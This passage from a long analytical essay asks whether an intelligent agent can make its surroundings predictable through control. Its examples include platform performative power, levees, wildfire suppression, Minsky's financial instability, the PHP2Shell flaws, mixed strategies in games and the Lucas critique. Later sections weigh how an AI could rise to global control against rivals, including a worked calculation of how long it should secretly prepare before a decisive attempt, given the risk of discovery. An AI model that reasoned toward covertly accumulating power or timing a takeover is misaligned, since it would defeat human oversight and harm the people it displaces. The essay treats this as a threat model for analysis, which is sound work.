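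An agent with rivals would value this kind of predictability because selective steering helps only the agent that does it, whereas a calm market helps everyone plan. Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the tools and the motive to steer this way. Their argument makes the practice plausible, but it is not evidence of how often platforms do it or how well it works.

### How much a platform can steer

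Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far a firm can change the people who use its service. For n users, it is

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current data about user u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between them. If the most disruptive change a video site could make would lead a quarter of its users to watch four more hours a week and not affect the rest, its performative power over viewing time is one hour a week. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of how much a traffic service could alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

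A firm with little performative power over people can gain little by steering them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns from past data has an expected error at most 4LP higher than one that steers as well as possible, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how quickly the error can change as the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the expected error by no more than 0.04.

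They then examine the source of this power with a model in which people adapt to a firm's rules. Suppose that a video site wants to promote channels with a quality score of at least 60. Creators can inflate their scores without making better videos, and they will do so by up to 10 points to get promoted. If the cutoff is 60, channels that deserve a 50 will get in. A site with no competitors can set the cutoff at 70. Creators who deserve a 60 then inflate their scores to 70, and those below 60 give up. The site now promotes exactly the channels it wanted, but for creators who only just qualify, the effort of inflating their scores cancels out the benefit of promotion.

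The site has less power over creators when they have alternatives. If creators could get 70 per cent of the benefit somewhere else, they would put in only 3 points' worth of effort, and the site could raise its cutoff only to 63. Performative power is greatest when a monopolist can set a separate rule for each person, because it can then push each person to their own limit.

With two identical sites and creators who always choose the better deal, performative power falls to zero. Each site sets its cutoff below the other's until going any lower would lose money. A site that asked for more would lose its creators to its rival, so it could no longer change what they do. Competition protects the creators but makes the sites' selections less accurate, because the sites promote weak channels until the losses on these cancel out the gains from good ones.

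This result depends on people switching freely between services, but many people use only one out of habit. When users are spread evenly over many firms, each firm still has some power, though less as the number of firms grows. With ten firms, a change by one reaches a tenth of the users. If the firms colluded, as AI pricing agents might also learn to do, they would together have the power of a monopoly.

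Hardt and colleagues made a first estimate of a search engine's performative power from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view to the second slot's 0.0233, an increase of about 21 per cent. This estimate is a minimum, because the search engine could have made other changes with larger effects. It assumes that what one person sees does not affect what others click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt later measured this power by experiment. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded what they clicked.

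Both studies measured how much a search engine can influence people, not how predictable it can make them. Moving the advertisement to the first slot brings the chance of a click, p, closer to 50 per cent, which raises the expected squared error of a click forecast, p(1 − p), from about 0.023 to 0.027. Hiding the advertisement would reduce that error to zero, because nobody could click on it.

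## Whether suppressing disturbances stores up larger ones

Texas oil regulators kept prices fairly stable for almost forty years, but the swings returned when there were no idle wells left to open. Forecasters who had relied on decades of steady inflation were badly wrong in 2021. Perhaps control often produces a long quiet period and then a worse shock than would otherwise have occurred. If so, an agent that reshapes its surroundings may only be moving uncertainty into rare disasters.

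### Less variation, less resilience

The best-known version of this argument comes from ecology. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, criticised managers who try to hold a forest, river or fishery to one steady state. They argued that control often succeeds at first but reduces the system's natural variation, which makes it less resilient, or less able to absorb a shock and recover. The system can then collapse under a shock it would once have survived.

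Suppose a pasture contains one grass that grows fast in wet years and another that survives droughts. A farmer irrigates it for thirty years, and the fast-growing grass crowds out the drought-resistant one. Yields are high and easy to forecast throughout. If the water then fails for one summer, the pasture dies, although the original mixture would have survived.

Holling and Meffe thought that more control could not solve the problem. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation". They also warned that command and control assumes that the problem is fairly simple and that effects are proportional to causes, which is seldom true in nature.

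The theory is hard to test because nobody has stated it precisely. *The Pathology of Command and Control* points out that even the works that popularized it describe it informally and inconsistently. Almost any disaster that follows a period of control can look like confirmation, so a fair test has to compare controlled places with similar uncontrolled ones.

### Building behind the levee

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows such a comparison because a levee has protected its right bank, but not its left, since the 1960s. In *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) found that the population grew faster behind the levee. In one pair of districts, the protected side had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was gaining 22 a year, while the unprotected side had 1,100 and was gaining 10.

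The record flood of 2017 covered 59 per cent of the protected land and 55 per cent of the unprotected land. It killed about 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The two areas have only about 111,000 and 146,000 inhabitants, so these rates amount to roughly three deaths compared with one or two. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that the levee had made people complacent, but they advise caution about the result. They also note that the levee had spared people damage in ordinary years.

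Evidence that levees attract building is stronger. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban expansion accelerated more on the protected land than in the surrounding county. Official rules encouraged this. An Army Corps of Engineers official quoted in *Unnatural Disaster* said that once a levee meets the federal flood insurance standard, the land behind it is no longer managed as a floodplain. Ding and colleagues think that later regulation may have gradually reversed the effect.

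Suppose a town of 1,000 houses loses 20 in a small flood about once a decade and 500 in a large flood about once a century. A levee stops the small floods but not the large ones, and the town then triples in size.

| | No levee | Levee, same town | Levee, larger town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Average loss per year (houses) | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Average yearly risk to each house | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
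| Loss in a great flood (houses) | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Chance of a decade without losses | 32% | 90% | 90% |

Each house is safer than before, and a forecast of no losses over the next ten years will usually be right. But the town loses more houses on average, and the worst case is three times as bad. The town needs to grow by only 40 per cent to cancel out the levee's benefit. Someone who has lived there for thirty years has about a 74 per cent chance of never having seen a flood there.

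### Putting out small fires

The danger behind a levee grows because people move there. In a forest, the danger can grow even if nobody moves in, because dead wood piles up when firefighters put out the fires that would have burned it.

Suppose each hectare gains a tonne of fuel a year and every fire burns all of it. Fires that come every 10 years burn 10 tonnes each, and fires that come every 50 years burn 50. Either way, 100 tonnes burn in a century. But if the damage from a fire grows with the square of the fuel burned, ten small fires do 1,000 units of damage in total and two large ones do 5,000. Suppression that reduced the number of fires from ten a century to two would then leave more years without fire but cause five times as much damage over the century.

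It is hard to measure how far real forests behave like this because firefighters work almost everywhere, leaving little land without suppression for comparison. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of fires under different policies in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024). With maximum suppression, the largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. Civil Beat's *Most wildfires are put out quickly but that's causing more severe fires* (2024) reports a similar concentration in real fires, with the 2 per cent that escape suppression causing about 98 per cent of the burned area in a typical year.

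This concentration doesn't show that suppressing fires leads to larger ones later. Kreider and colleagues used the same weather and the same amount of fuel for both policies, so the difference comes entirely from which fires the firefighters put out. If they extinguish every mild fire, all the remaining fires will be severe, even if none is worse than it would have been without suppression.

When fuel built up at historical rates in Kreider and colleagues' simulation, the burned area doubled every 19 years under maximum suppression and every 94 years without it. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, but its advantage shrank as fuel accumulated. The researchers set the fuel levels themselves, so the simulation shows the effect of extra fuel but doesn't measure how much of that fuel suppression causes.

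Firefighting did better in another simulation, reported in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*. Strong active suppression cut the burned area in a Mediterranean landscape by up to about 89 per cent, and large fires made up a smaller share of the area that still burned.

Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy that concentrates on suppressing the more intense fires and lets more of the mild ones burn. Under this policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 15 to 17 per cent lower than with no suppression. The harm in their simulations therefore comes more from removing the easiest disturbances first than from suppression itself.

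### Calm markets and heavy borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky thought calm has a similar effect on borrowers. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he argued that long prosperity moves an economy from safe towards fragile borrowing, so a crisis doesn't need a large outside shock.

If a landlord collects £100,000 a year in rent and pays 5 per cent interest on a debt of £1 million, the rent covers the £50,000 of interest and a £40,000 repayment of the loan. Minsky called this hedge finance. If the debt is £1.8 million, the rent covers the £90,000 of interest but little of the loan itself, so the landlord has to keep renewing it. Minsky called this speculative finance. If the debt is £2.4 million, the interest is £120,000 and the landlord must borrow more to pay it, which Minsky called Ponzi finance.

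If interest rates rise to 6 per cent, the landlord who owes £1 million can still barely make the payments, but the one who owes £1.8 million needs £108,000 for interest alone and has become a Ponzi borrower. A small shock that would be harmless in a cautious economy is therefore dangerous once borrowers have grown used to good times.

Banks can make this worse by following their own safety rules. A bank with £10 million of capital might limit its investments so that a fall in prices of two standard deviations would lose it no more than that amount. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent, it can hold £50 million of assets. If the standard deviation drops to 5 per cent after some calm years, it can hold £100 million. A 12 per cent fall in prices would have cost the bank £6 million before, but would now cost it £12 million and make it insolvent.

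Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested Minsky's claim on share prices from 60 countries, some going back to 1800, and 259 banking crises. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once they allowed for inflation, public debt and other factors. For each percentage point that volatility stayed below its trend over five years, the risk of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. That is a large increase for a typical rich country, which has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, a yearly risk of 2.7 per cent. Lending and banks' reliance on borrowed money also grew after calm periods.

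People often cite the years before the 2008 financial crisis as the leading example. From the mid-1980s, output and inflation in the United States were unusually steady, and American share prices were calm shortly before the crash. But the crisis did not follow two decades of calm in share prices worldwide. Across the countries that Danielsson and colleagues compared, share prices were on average more volatile in 1985–2006 than in any earlier period they examined. This does not necessarily contradict their finding, because they measured each country's volatility against its own trend.

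Share prices were much calmer from 1949 to 1972, when rich countries had very few banking crises. During those years, governments restricted bank lending and flows of money between countries, so banks couldn't easily respond to calm by taking larger risks. Danielsson and colleagues' 2016 version of the study likewise found a stronger effect where regulation was lighter.

Other explanations of the 2008 crisis give calm a smaller role. Austrian-school economists blame central banks for making credit too cheap, whereas Minsky, according to the American think tank AIER, saw growing risk as a natural by-product of prosperity. The economist John Taylor also blamed low American interest rates in the early 2000s. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, pointed to large inflows of savings from abroad. Gary Gorton described the crisis as a run on short-term loans between financial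 firms.

Low interest rates could have both calmed markets and encouraged borrowing, without the calm causing the borrowing. Danielsson and colleagues' main control variables don't include interest rates, so their results don't rule this out. It is also unclear how much of the calm came from monetary policy, since better policy is only one possible reason inflation became steadier. The evidence supports Minsky's mechanism, but it doesn't show that successful control of inflation caused the crash.

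### One fault in every copy

Shared standards make equipment and software easier to use together, but they can also lead to common-mode failure, in which a single fault affects every copy of a component at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 websites has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year. If they run unrelated software, an average of 10 are broken into each year, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they run identical software and break-ins happen only when someone exploits a shared flaw, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99, because all 1,000 sites are broken into in about one year in 100 and none in the other years.

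According to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), the programming language PHP runs some 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Both flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request to a PHP website uses.

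The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one in 2024. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and each possible repair risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team struggled to choose a repair, and work repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault.

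By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. In November, Arghire (2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the same line of attack, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

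Standardisation also helped with the repair, because one set of fixes served everyone and the biggest hosting companies could prepare before the public release. The copies were also less alike than the 70 per cent figure implies, and an attack that works on one server may fail on another with different memory limits or web-server software. Whittaker thinks luck helped too, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The case shows how one old fault can threaten most of the web, but by late October this one had not caused the common-mode disaster that many people feared.

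### When small and large failures fall together

Air travel is a strong counterexample to the idea that control only postpones disaster. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Crews report near misses as well as accidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order the same repair on every aircraft of a type.

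A standard design can still spread a fault to every aircraft that uses it. The same flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, but aviation as a whole kept working because airlines had other aircraft.

Two ways of suppressing measles can have opposite effects on the potential size of a later outbreak. Quarantine may keep the disease out of a country for years, but every child born in the meantime can catch it, so the number of people at risk grows. Vaccination prevents outbreaks by making people immune, which reduces that number.

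Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. If 95 per cent of people are immune, that number falls to 0.75, and one imported case leads to about four cases in total. If only 90 per cent are immune, the number is 1.5, and an outbreak can grow. Vaccination therefore reduces both small and large outbreaks, but only while enough people keep getting vaccinated.

Engineers can make redundancy work in the same way if the spare parts don't share a weakness. Suppose a computer has a 1 per cent chance of failing independently of any others and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing because of a design flaw that every copy shares. Adding identical computers soon makes the first risk negligible but leaves the second unchanged. A backup with an unrelated design and a 1 per cent chance of failing would cut the second risk to 0.001 per cent. NASA's Space Shuttle carried four computers running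 the same flight software and a fifth running software from a different team.

Suppression is safest when it doesn't let hidden stress build up and doesn't draw more people or property into danger. It also helps to keep some variety in reserve and to watch for rare disasters, not just everyday losses. The cases differ on all of these:

| Case | Hidden stress | Exposure | Variety in reserve | Attention to rare disasters |
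|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levees without building limits | Builds up little | Grows as people move in | Depends on other defences | Often fades in quiet years |
| Putting out every fire possible | Fuel builds up | Grows if people build nearby | Falls as mild fires disappear | Weak, as severe fires escape |
| Lending in calm markets | Debt builds up | Grows as banks take larger positions | Falls if banks hold similar assets | Weak if limits rely on recent prices |
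| PHP before the 2026 fixes | Old flaws remained | Very large | Some, in how servers were set up | Slow, then intense |
| Measles vaccination | Stays low if coverage is high | Changes little | Other controls remain available | Strong where officials track coverage |
| Airlines | Reporting exposes faults | Grows with traffic | Different aircraft and backup systems | Strong |

No single condition decides the outcome. Air traffic has grown greatly, for example, but the risk per flight has fallen fast enough to offset the growth. Levees can be worth building if the benefits of living on a floodplain outweigh the larger losses in a great flood.

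### Where greater intelligence would help

Greater intelligence would probably help most in finding hidden stress. Within two weeks of Calif starting work, AI-assisted audits showed how serious the PHP problem was, after developers had spent two years without finding a practical attack. But better detection alone would not have been enough. The developers already knew something was wrong, but they lacked a way to agree on a repair and enough people to carry it out, which the PHP Foundation called "a structural failure".

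Exposure depends much more on other people's choices. A capable agent might predict that a town will spread behind a new levee, but it would need authority over land or insurance to prevent this. Its success could make the problem worse, because people have more reason to build in a dangerous place if they trust whoever is protecting them.

Maintaining variety usually takes resources every year but brings a benefit only rarely. Greater intelligence could help an agent judge which reserves to keep, but an agent that is too confident in its forecasts may decide that it needs none. If many organisations relied on copies of the same AI system, the copies could also share a flaw, just as language models often chose the same wrong answer to questions about Colombian law.

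Rare disasters are hard to study because there are few of them. A century of river records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no flood of a size that occurs once in a hundred years on average. An institution meant to last a million years would have to prepare for far rarer events. A more intelligent agent would still lack the missing observations, though it might build better physical models and notice warnings in small failures.

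Better forecasting could also help an agent choose which disturbances to leave alone. Letting a mild fire burn is safe only if it stays mild, so firefighters need a good forecast of the wind and the state of the fuel for as long as the fire burns. That period is short enough for better forecasting to be useful. Officials would still have to accept the smoke, and perhaps some damage, from a fire they could have put out.

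## Whether rivals can undo the control, and who gets it first

A fire spreads according to wind and fuel, regardless of what firefighters forecast, but people can find out what someone expects of them and do something else. They can also undo an opponent's changes, so an agent with rivals has to defend the changes it makes.

An agent may struggle to keep control even against less intelligent rivals. One commenter in the debate over superintelligence and chaos pointed out that a fast feedback loop lets a much less intelligent rival cancel the agent's influence. Suppose the agent makes a tiny change that would grow fivefold every hour. A rival who checks every hour and removes more than 80 per cent of any departure from normal will make the change shrink, without knowing who caused it or why. The agent then has to keep making changes or disable the rival.

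### A game that forecasting can't win

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins £1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses £1 if they differ. If the opponent plays heads with probability p, and the matcher knows p exactly, the matcher's best chance of winning a round is

the larger of p and 1 − p

In matching pennies, a matcher who always plays heads wins 70 per cent of the time against someone who plays heads 70 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent against someone who tosses the coin. Against the coin-tosser, even a matcher with a perfect model of the opponent's mind does no better than one who guesses.

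People rarely randomise well unaided. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes a Bell Labs machine that exploited this weakness when playing penny-matching against people. A more recent program beat 27 of 30 volunteers at a similar game. But players can remove the patterns that such programs rely on by letting a fair coin decide their moves.

Removing one of an opponent's options works even when the opponent's choice can't be forecast. A guard who can watch only one of a warehouse's two doors will catch a burglar half the time if the burglar tosses a coin to choose. If the guard bricks up one door, the burglar has to use the other and gets caught every time, even though the guard knows no more about the burglar's mind than before. The burglar may still look for another way in, such as a window.

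Making an option expensive can have much less effect than removing it. Suppose a third party fines the matcher's opponent £1 for playing tails. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the opponent still plays tails half the time, because any other mix would let the matcher win more often. The matcher now plays heads three quarters of the time, so tails wins often enough to offset the fine. The opponent stops playing tails only if the fine exceeds £2, the difference between winning and losing a round.

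Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether AI models understand this. In one version of the game, the matcher's prize for winning with one option was eight times the basic prize. The matcher should still choose each option half the time. When allowed to reason, all six models chose the option with the big prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of trials, about as often as people had in an earlier experiment. In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix but then settled on a single action.

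The models also failed when Foster told them what mix to use. When asked to pick one of two letters with a probability of one third, they nearly always picked the other. Giving them a random number generator cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, but some models often ignored the generator in the game. Foster estimates that an opponent could earn 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, with no detectable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

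An AI agent can therefore be quite predictable to a rival who has studied other copies of it. A developer who knows the right mix of actions can easily fix this by prescribing that mix and supplying the agent with random numbers. A superhuman agent would presumably randomize its actions without this help, but its human opponents could also randomize theirs.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a further obstacle when players don't know what their opponents want. They replaced the money with prizes such as ice cream and crisps, so neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. If A is sure B will play tails, A plays tails too. But if B can predict this, B plays heads and A's forecast is wrong.

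Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. For example, if B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if the values she places on the four prizes make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. If those values could fall anywhere in a range, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

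Foster and Young prove that in some games of this kind at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever method of learning they use. In the published version of their paper, they claim only that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which could be small. An outsider may still find steady patterns in the players' average choices. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational, so it doesn't rule out that an AI could predict people if it understood them much better than they understood it.

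Economists face a related problem called the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in 1976. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under past policies. If the government changes its policy, people revise their expectations and behave differently, so the model may fail to predict the new policy's effects.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Firms bring their purchases forward if they expect the credit to end soon, but have little reason to do so if they expect it to be permanent. On Lucas's rough figures, a credit that typically lasts one year and follows five years without one would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as a permanent credit. A forecaster who assumed that every credit was permanent would badly underestimate the investment that a temporary one stimulates.

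Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how much this matters for central banks. A simple forecasting model might estimate how much of the output gap, the difference between actual and normal output, carries over from one period to the next. One of Rudebusch's formulas shows how that number changes when a central bank starts to respond more strongly to inflation and output:

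| Role of expectations in people's decisions | Carry-over with a weak response | Carry-over with a strong response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Small | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Very large | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch then simulated an economy of forward-looking people, using estimates of how American monetary policy had actually changed. A simple model fitted to the simulated data stayed very stable despite those changes. Later critics replied that the usual tests miss shifts in a model's fit when economic shocks become smaller at the same time, and they found more evidence for Lucas's effect after correcting for this. People's responses can make a forecast fail, but they don't always change enough to do so.

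Lucas also suggested that people's responses are easier to forecast when a government announces a clear rule and keeps to it, because people then know what to expect and economists can study how they behave under such rules. Secret or improvised changes have neither advantage. An AI that manipulated an economy covertly would therefore give up one of the best ways of making people predictable.

### Controlling people without reading their minds

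AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a person whose brain behaves chaotically. The controller must supply signals of the same kind as the disturbances the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, so that each correction arrives before the error has grown too large.

In one small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In whole-brain measurements during an epileptic seizure, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Even at the slower rate, a controller would have only three to five seconds before an error grew about a thousandfold (ten doublings). Researchers disagree about whether normal whole-brain activity is chaotic at all.

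The right kind of signal may be even harder to provide. If the random motion of a molecule can grow until it changes a decision, a controller would have to make molecular-scale corrections inside the skull. But if neural firing averages out molecular noise, the important disturbances are sights and sounds from outside, which a controller might be able to supply. AI Impacts thinks complete control of a brain is impossible but doesn't rule out a good deal of partial control.

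Some experiments show that a simple stimulus can sometimes make chaotic neural activity more regular without correcting each neuron's errors as they arise. The neurons that process smell in rabbits normally fire chaotically, but they switch to a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned. This is still far from controlling what an animal does.

Laws, prices and force can coarsely control behaviour without meeting either of AI Impacts' conditions. A locked cell keeps a prisoner in one place even though nobody can predict his thoughts. A price can control a total even when individual choices are nearly random. Suppose each of 10,000 drivers independently has a 60 per cent chance of driving into a city on a given day, and a toll reduces this to 40 per cent. The city can then expect between 3,900 and 4,100 cars on most days, without knowing which drivers will come.

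This kind of control relies on averages being easier to predict in large groups, which requires that people don't all change their minds together. If a protest raises each of 10,000 drivers' chances of coming by 10 percentage points, about 1,000 more cars arrive. Control also fails when one person's decision is enough to cause disaster, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes that decision. If an institution has 10,000 guards, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so.

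An agent that wants steady traffic or tax revenue may therefore need only rough control of people. The task is much harder if the agent needs every guard to stay loyal, unless it can replace the guards or limit the damage any one of them can do.

### Puppet-masters and psychohistorians

The less of its world an AI could control directly, the more it would need to forecast people. Petillo distinguishes two possibilities in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, an essay on the limits of AI control. A puppet-master commands robots and factories that it designed itself, so it faces little danger of rebellion and has to deal mainly with outside threats. A psychohistorian has to guide a complicated world with small nudges and forecast how it will respond.

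The second name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which Hari Seldon uses mathematics to predict the course of history. Petillo argues that an AI able to survive without people would resemble Seldon but face a more chaotic world. Its models would often be wrong, gentle interventions would not keep events on course, and forceful interventions would have larger unintended effects. In the novels, a single powerful individual disrupts Seldon's plan, but Petillo expects a real AI to face countless disruptions, large and small.

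One critic replied that these are points on a spectrum, because chaotic systems vary within bounds, like those Dyson described for New Jersey's temperatures. A very capable AI could therefore build systems that stay within known limits. It could also run them below full capacity and keep backups, so that small errors get corrected before they add up.

Petillo accepted that there is real disagreement about how tightly chaos is bounded, but said the distinction concerns how directly an AI controls its world, not how chaotic that world is. The AI's own machinery also matters, because some of its components learn. If the AI introduces a new technology, it has to forecast how the world will settle afterwards and how the results might change what it learns and values, and known limits on the weather don't help much with either forecast.

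The critic's view seems right for many physical systems, since an AI could manage a power station much as people do. Petillo's concern is more serious for new technologies and for components that learn. The same AI could be a puppet-master inside its factories and a psychohistorian in its dealings with governments. If its factories could keep running whatever governments did, it might not need to forecast governments well, but governments can cut off electricity and seize buildings.

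The critic also conceded that an AI's rise to global control would be harder to predict than the final state, and might depend on the sort of nudges a psychohistorian uses. This matters because an AI has to get through its rise before it can have a puppet-master's control.

### The power needed to reshape

A guard can brick up a warehouse door only if the owner allows it. Similarly, someone who can change laws, roads or supply chains already has some power over them. This makes the argument for endogenous predictability circular. An AI is supposed to win power by planning far ahead, to plan far ahead by reshaping its surroundings, and to reshape them by using power it already has.

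The circle is less of a problem if an agent can start small. A firm can standardise its own warehouse without controlling an industry, then use the savings to buy a second one. Each area it secures gives it resources and a steadier base for securing the next. People may also give an AI power because they find it useful. For example, they might let it run a port because it does so better than the previous managers, and it would not have needed superhuman foresight to win that control.

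But rivals may respond as the agent grows. Suppose that each year it gains new holdings worth 10 per cent of what it already has, while rivals take back 2 per cent, so it grows by 8 per cent a year. If the share that rivals take back rises from 2 per cent by 4 percentage points for every tenth of the market the agent controls, growth stops at a fifth of the market, where gains and losses are both 10 per cent. If the share rises by only 2 percentage points for every tenth, growth stops at two fifths.

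States often respond to a rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful by building up their own forces or forming alliances against it (McCallion, 2024, *Grand Strategy*). They don't always succeed. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, studied eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. This suggests that an agent accumulating power gradually might succeed, but the cases concern human states, which could not copy their best generals or run them at high speed.

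An agent that grows gradually may also reach a threshold it can't cross in small steps. People who tolerate an AI as a port manager may unite to resist it once it tries to control the army. It would then have to win a contest whose outcome it couldn't yet make predictable. Its ability to forecast and reshape its own ports would help it prepare, but its opponents' plans would remain uncertain.

Waiting helps only if preparation raises the agent's chance of success by more than the risk of discovery lowers it. Suppose an immediate attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and each year of preparation adds 2 percentage points. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that rivals discover the plan and stop it, the agent does best to wait about 25 years, which raises its overall chance to about 60 per cent. If the yearly chance of discovery is 5 per cent, any delay lowers the overall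 chance.

Reshaping therefore better explains how an agent could enlarge or keep an advantage than how it could win a decisive contest from a weak position. The argument for lock-in is separate, because it starts after the agent has won. The gradual route avoids the circularity only if there is no such threshold to cross, or if people hand over enough control before they see a reason to resist.

### People with AI, and several agents at once

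People with good AI tools could do much of the same reshaping, just as Barak and Edelman expect such people to compete with an AI that makes long-term plans. They would start with an important advantage because they already own the land, write the laws and operate the power stations. An AI could help a city design more reliable roads even if it had no authority to build them. A legitimate government can also announce its rules openly, which makes Lucas's approach easier to use.

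People would also have disadvantages. They can take years to agree on a building code, and the next government may repeal it. Copies of an AI might coordinate faster if they shared the same aims. People might keep up with a hostile AI by letting their own AI systems make more of the decisions, but they might also lose some control to those systems.

Good forecasting gives an agent less of an advantage when its rivals forecast well too. *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, a simulation study, modelled agents that compete for a resource and act on predictions. When only a few agents predicted and the rest simply followed the resource, the predictive agents did better than the rest and gained from predicting further ahead. When many agents predicted, those that predicted further ahead obtained less of the resource, and even a small amount of prediction made the system unlikely to settle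 down.

A related effect occurs in financial markets, which AI Impacts calls "anti-inductive" because someone who finds a pattern in prices will probably trade on it until it disappears. Two agents that exploit the same regularity may destroy it for both.

Petillo expects several psychohistorians to create "exponential uncertainty", but gives no calculation. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves a more precise result about forecasters who influence the outcome they predict. A simplified example with traffic apps shows how the problem arises.

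Suppose 100 cars a minute would use a road if no app made a forecast. Each app's forecast drives away as many cars as it predicts, because its users avoid the expected traffic. After seeing the actual traffic, each app moves its forecast a fraction η of the way towards it. If n identical apps all make the same forecast, any error is multiplied at each round by

1 − η(1 + n)

The forecasts settle down if this number is between −1 and 1. With η at 0.5, they behave as follows:

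| Number of apps | Correct forecast (cars per minute) | Error multiplied each round by | An error of 1 car after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | −0.5 | 0.03 cars |
| 4 | 20 | −1.5 | 7.6 cars |

With four apps, a high forecast drives away too many cars, so the apps lower their forecasts too far and the road fills up again. A forecast of 20 cars would still be correct, but the apps never settle on it. If they cut η to 0.2, the multiplier becomes zero and they reach it in one round.

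In Piliouras and Yu's more complicated model, forecasts stay within bounds, and forecasters who update cautiously enough reach a stable outcome with the smallest possible total error. But the system can become formally chaotic at any fixed speed of updating once the forecasters' combined influence is large enough. This can also happen with a single forecaster. One app with four times the influence would cause the same swings as the four separate apps, so merging them would not by itself make traffic predictable.

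A single company could slow its updates without anyone else's agreement, but four competitors might each prefer to react quickly while the others wait. If they agreed on a common update schedule, they could all forecast better and still run separate businesses. Rivals in a war have less reason to cooperate, because each may gain more from making the other's plans fail than from improving its own forecasts.

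## What AI systems do in prepared and unprepared surroundings

The traffic apps that disrupt one another's forecasts exist only in a mathematical model, but the behaviour of real AI systems can also provide evidence about predictability. If people can make the world easier to plan in, AI systems should accomplish more in surroundings that people have prepared than in unprepared ones. AI agents might also begin to do some of this preparation themselves.

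### Mathematics with every step checked

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

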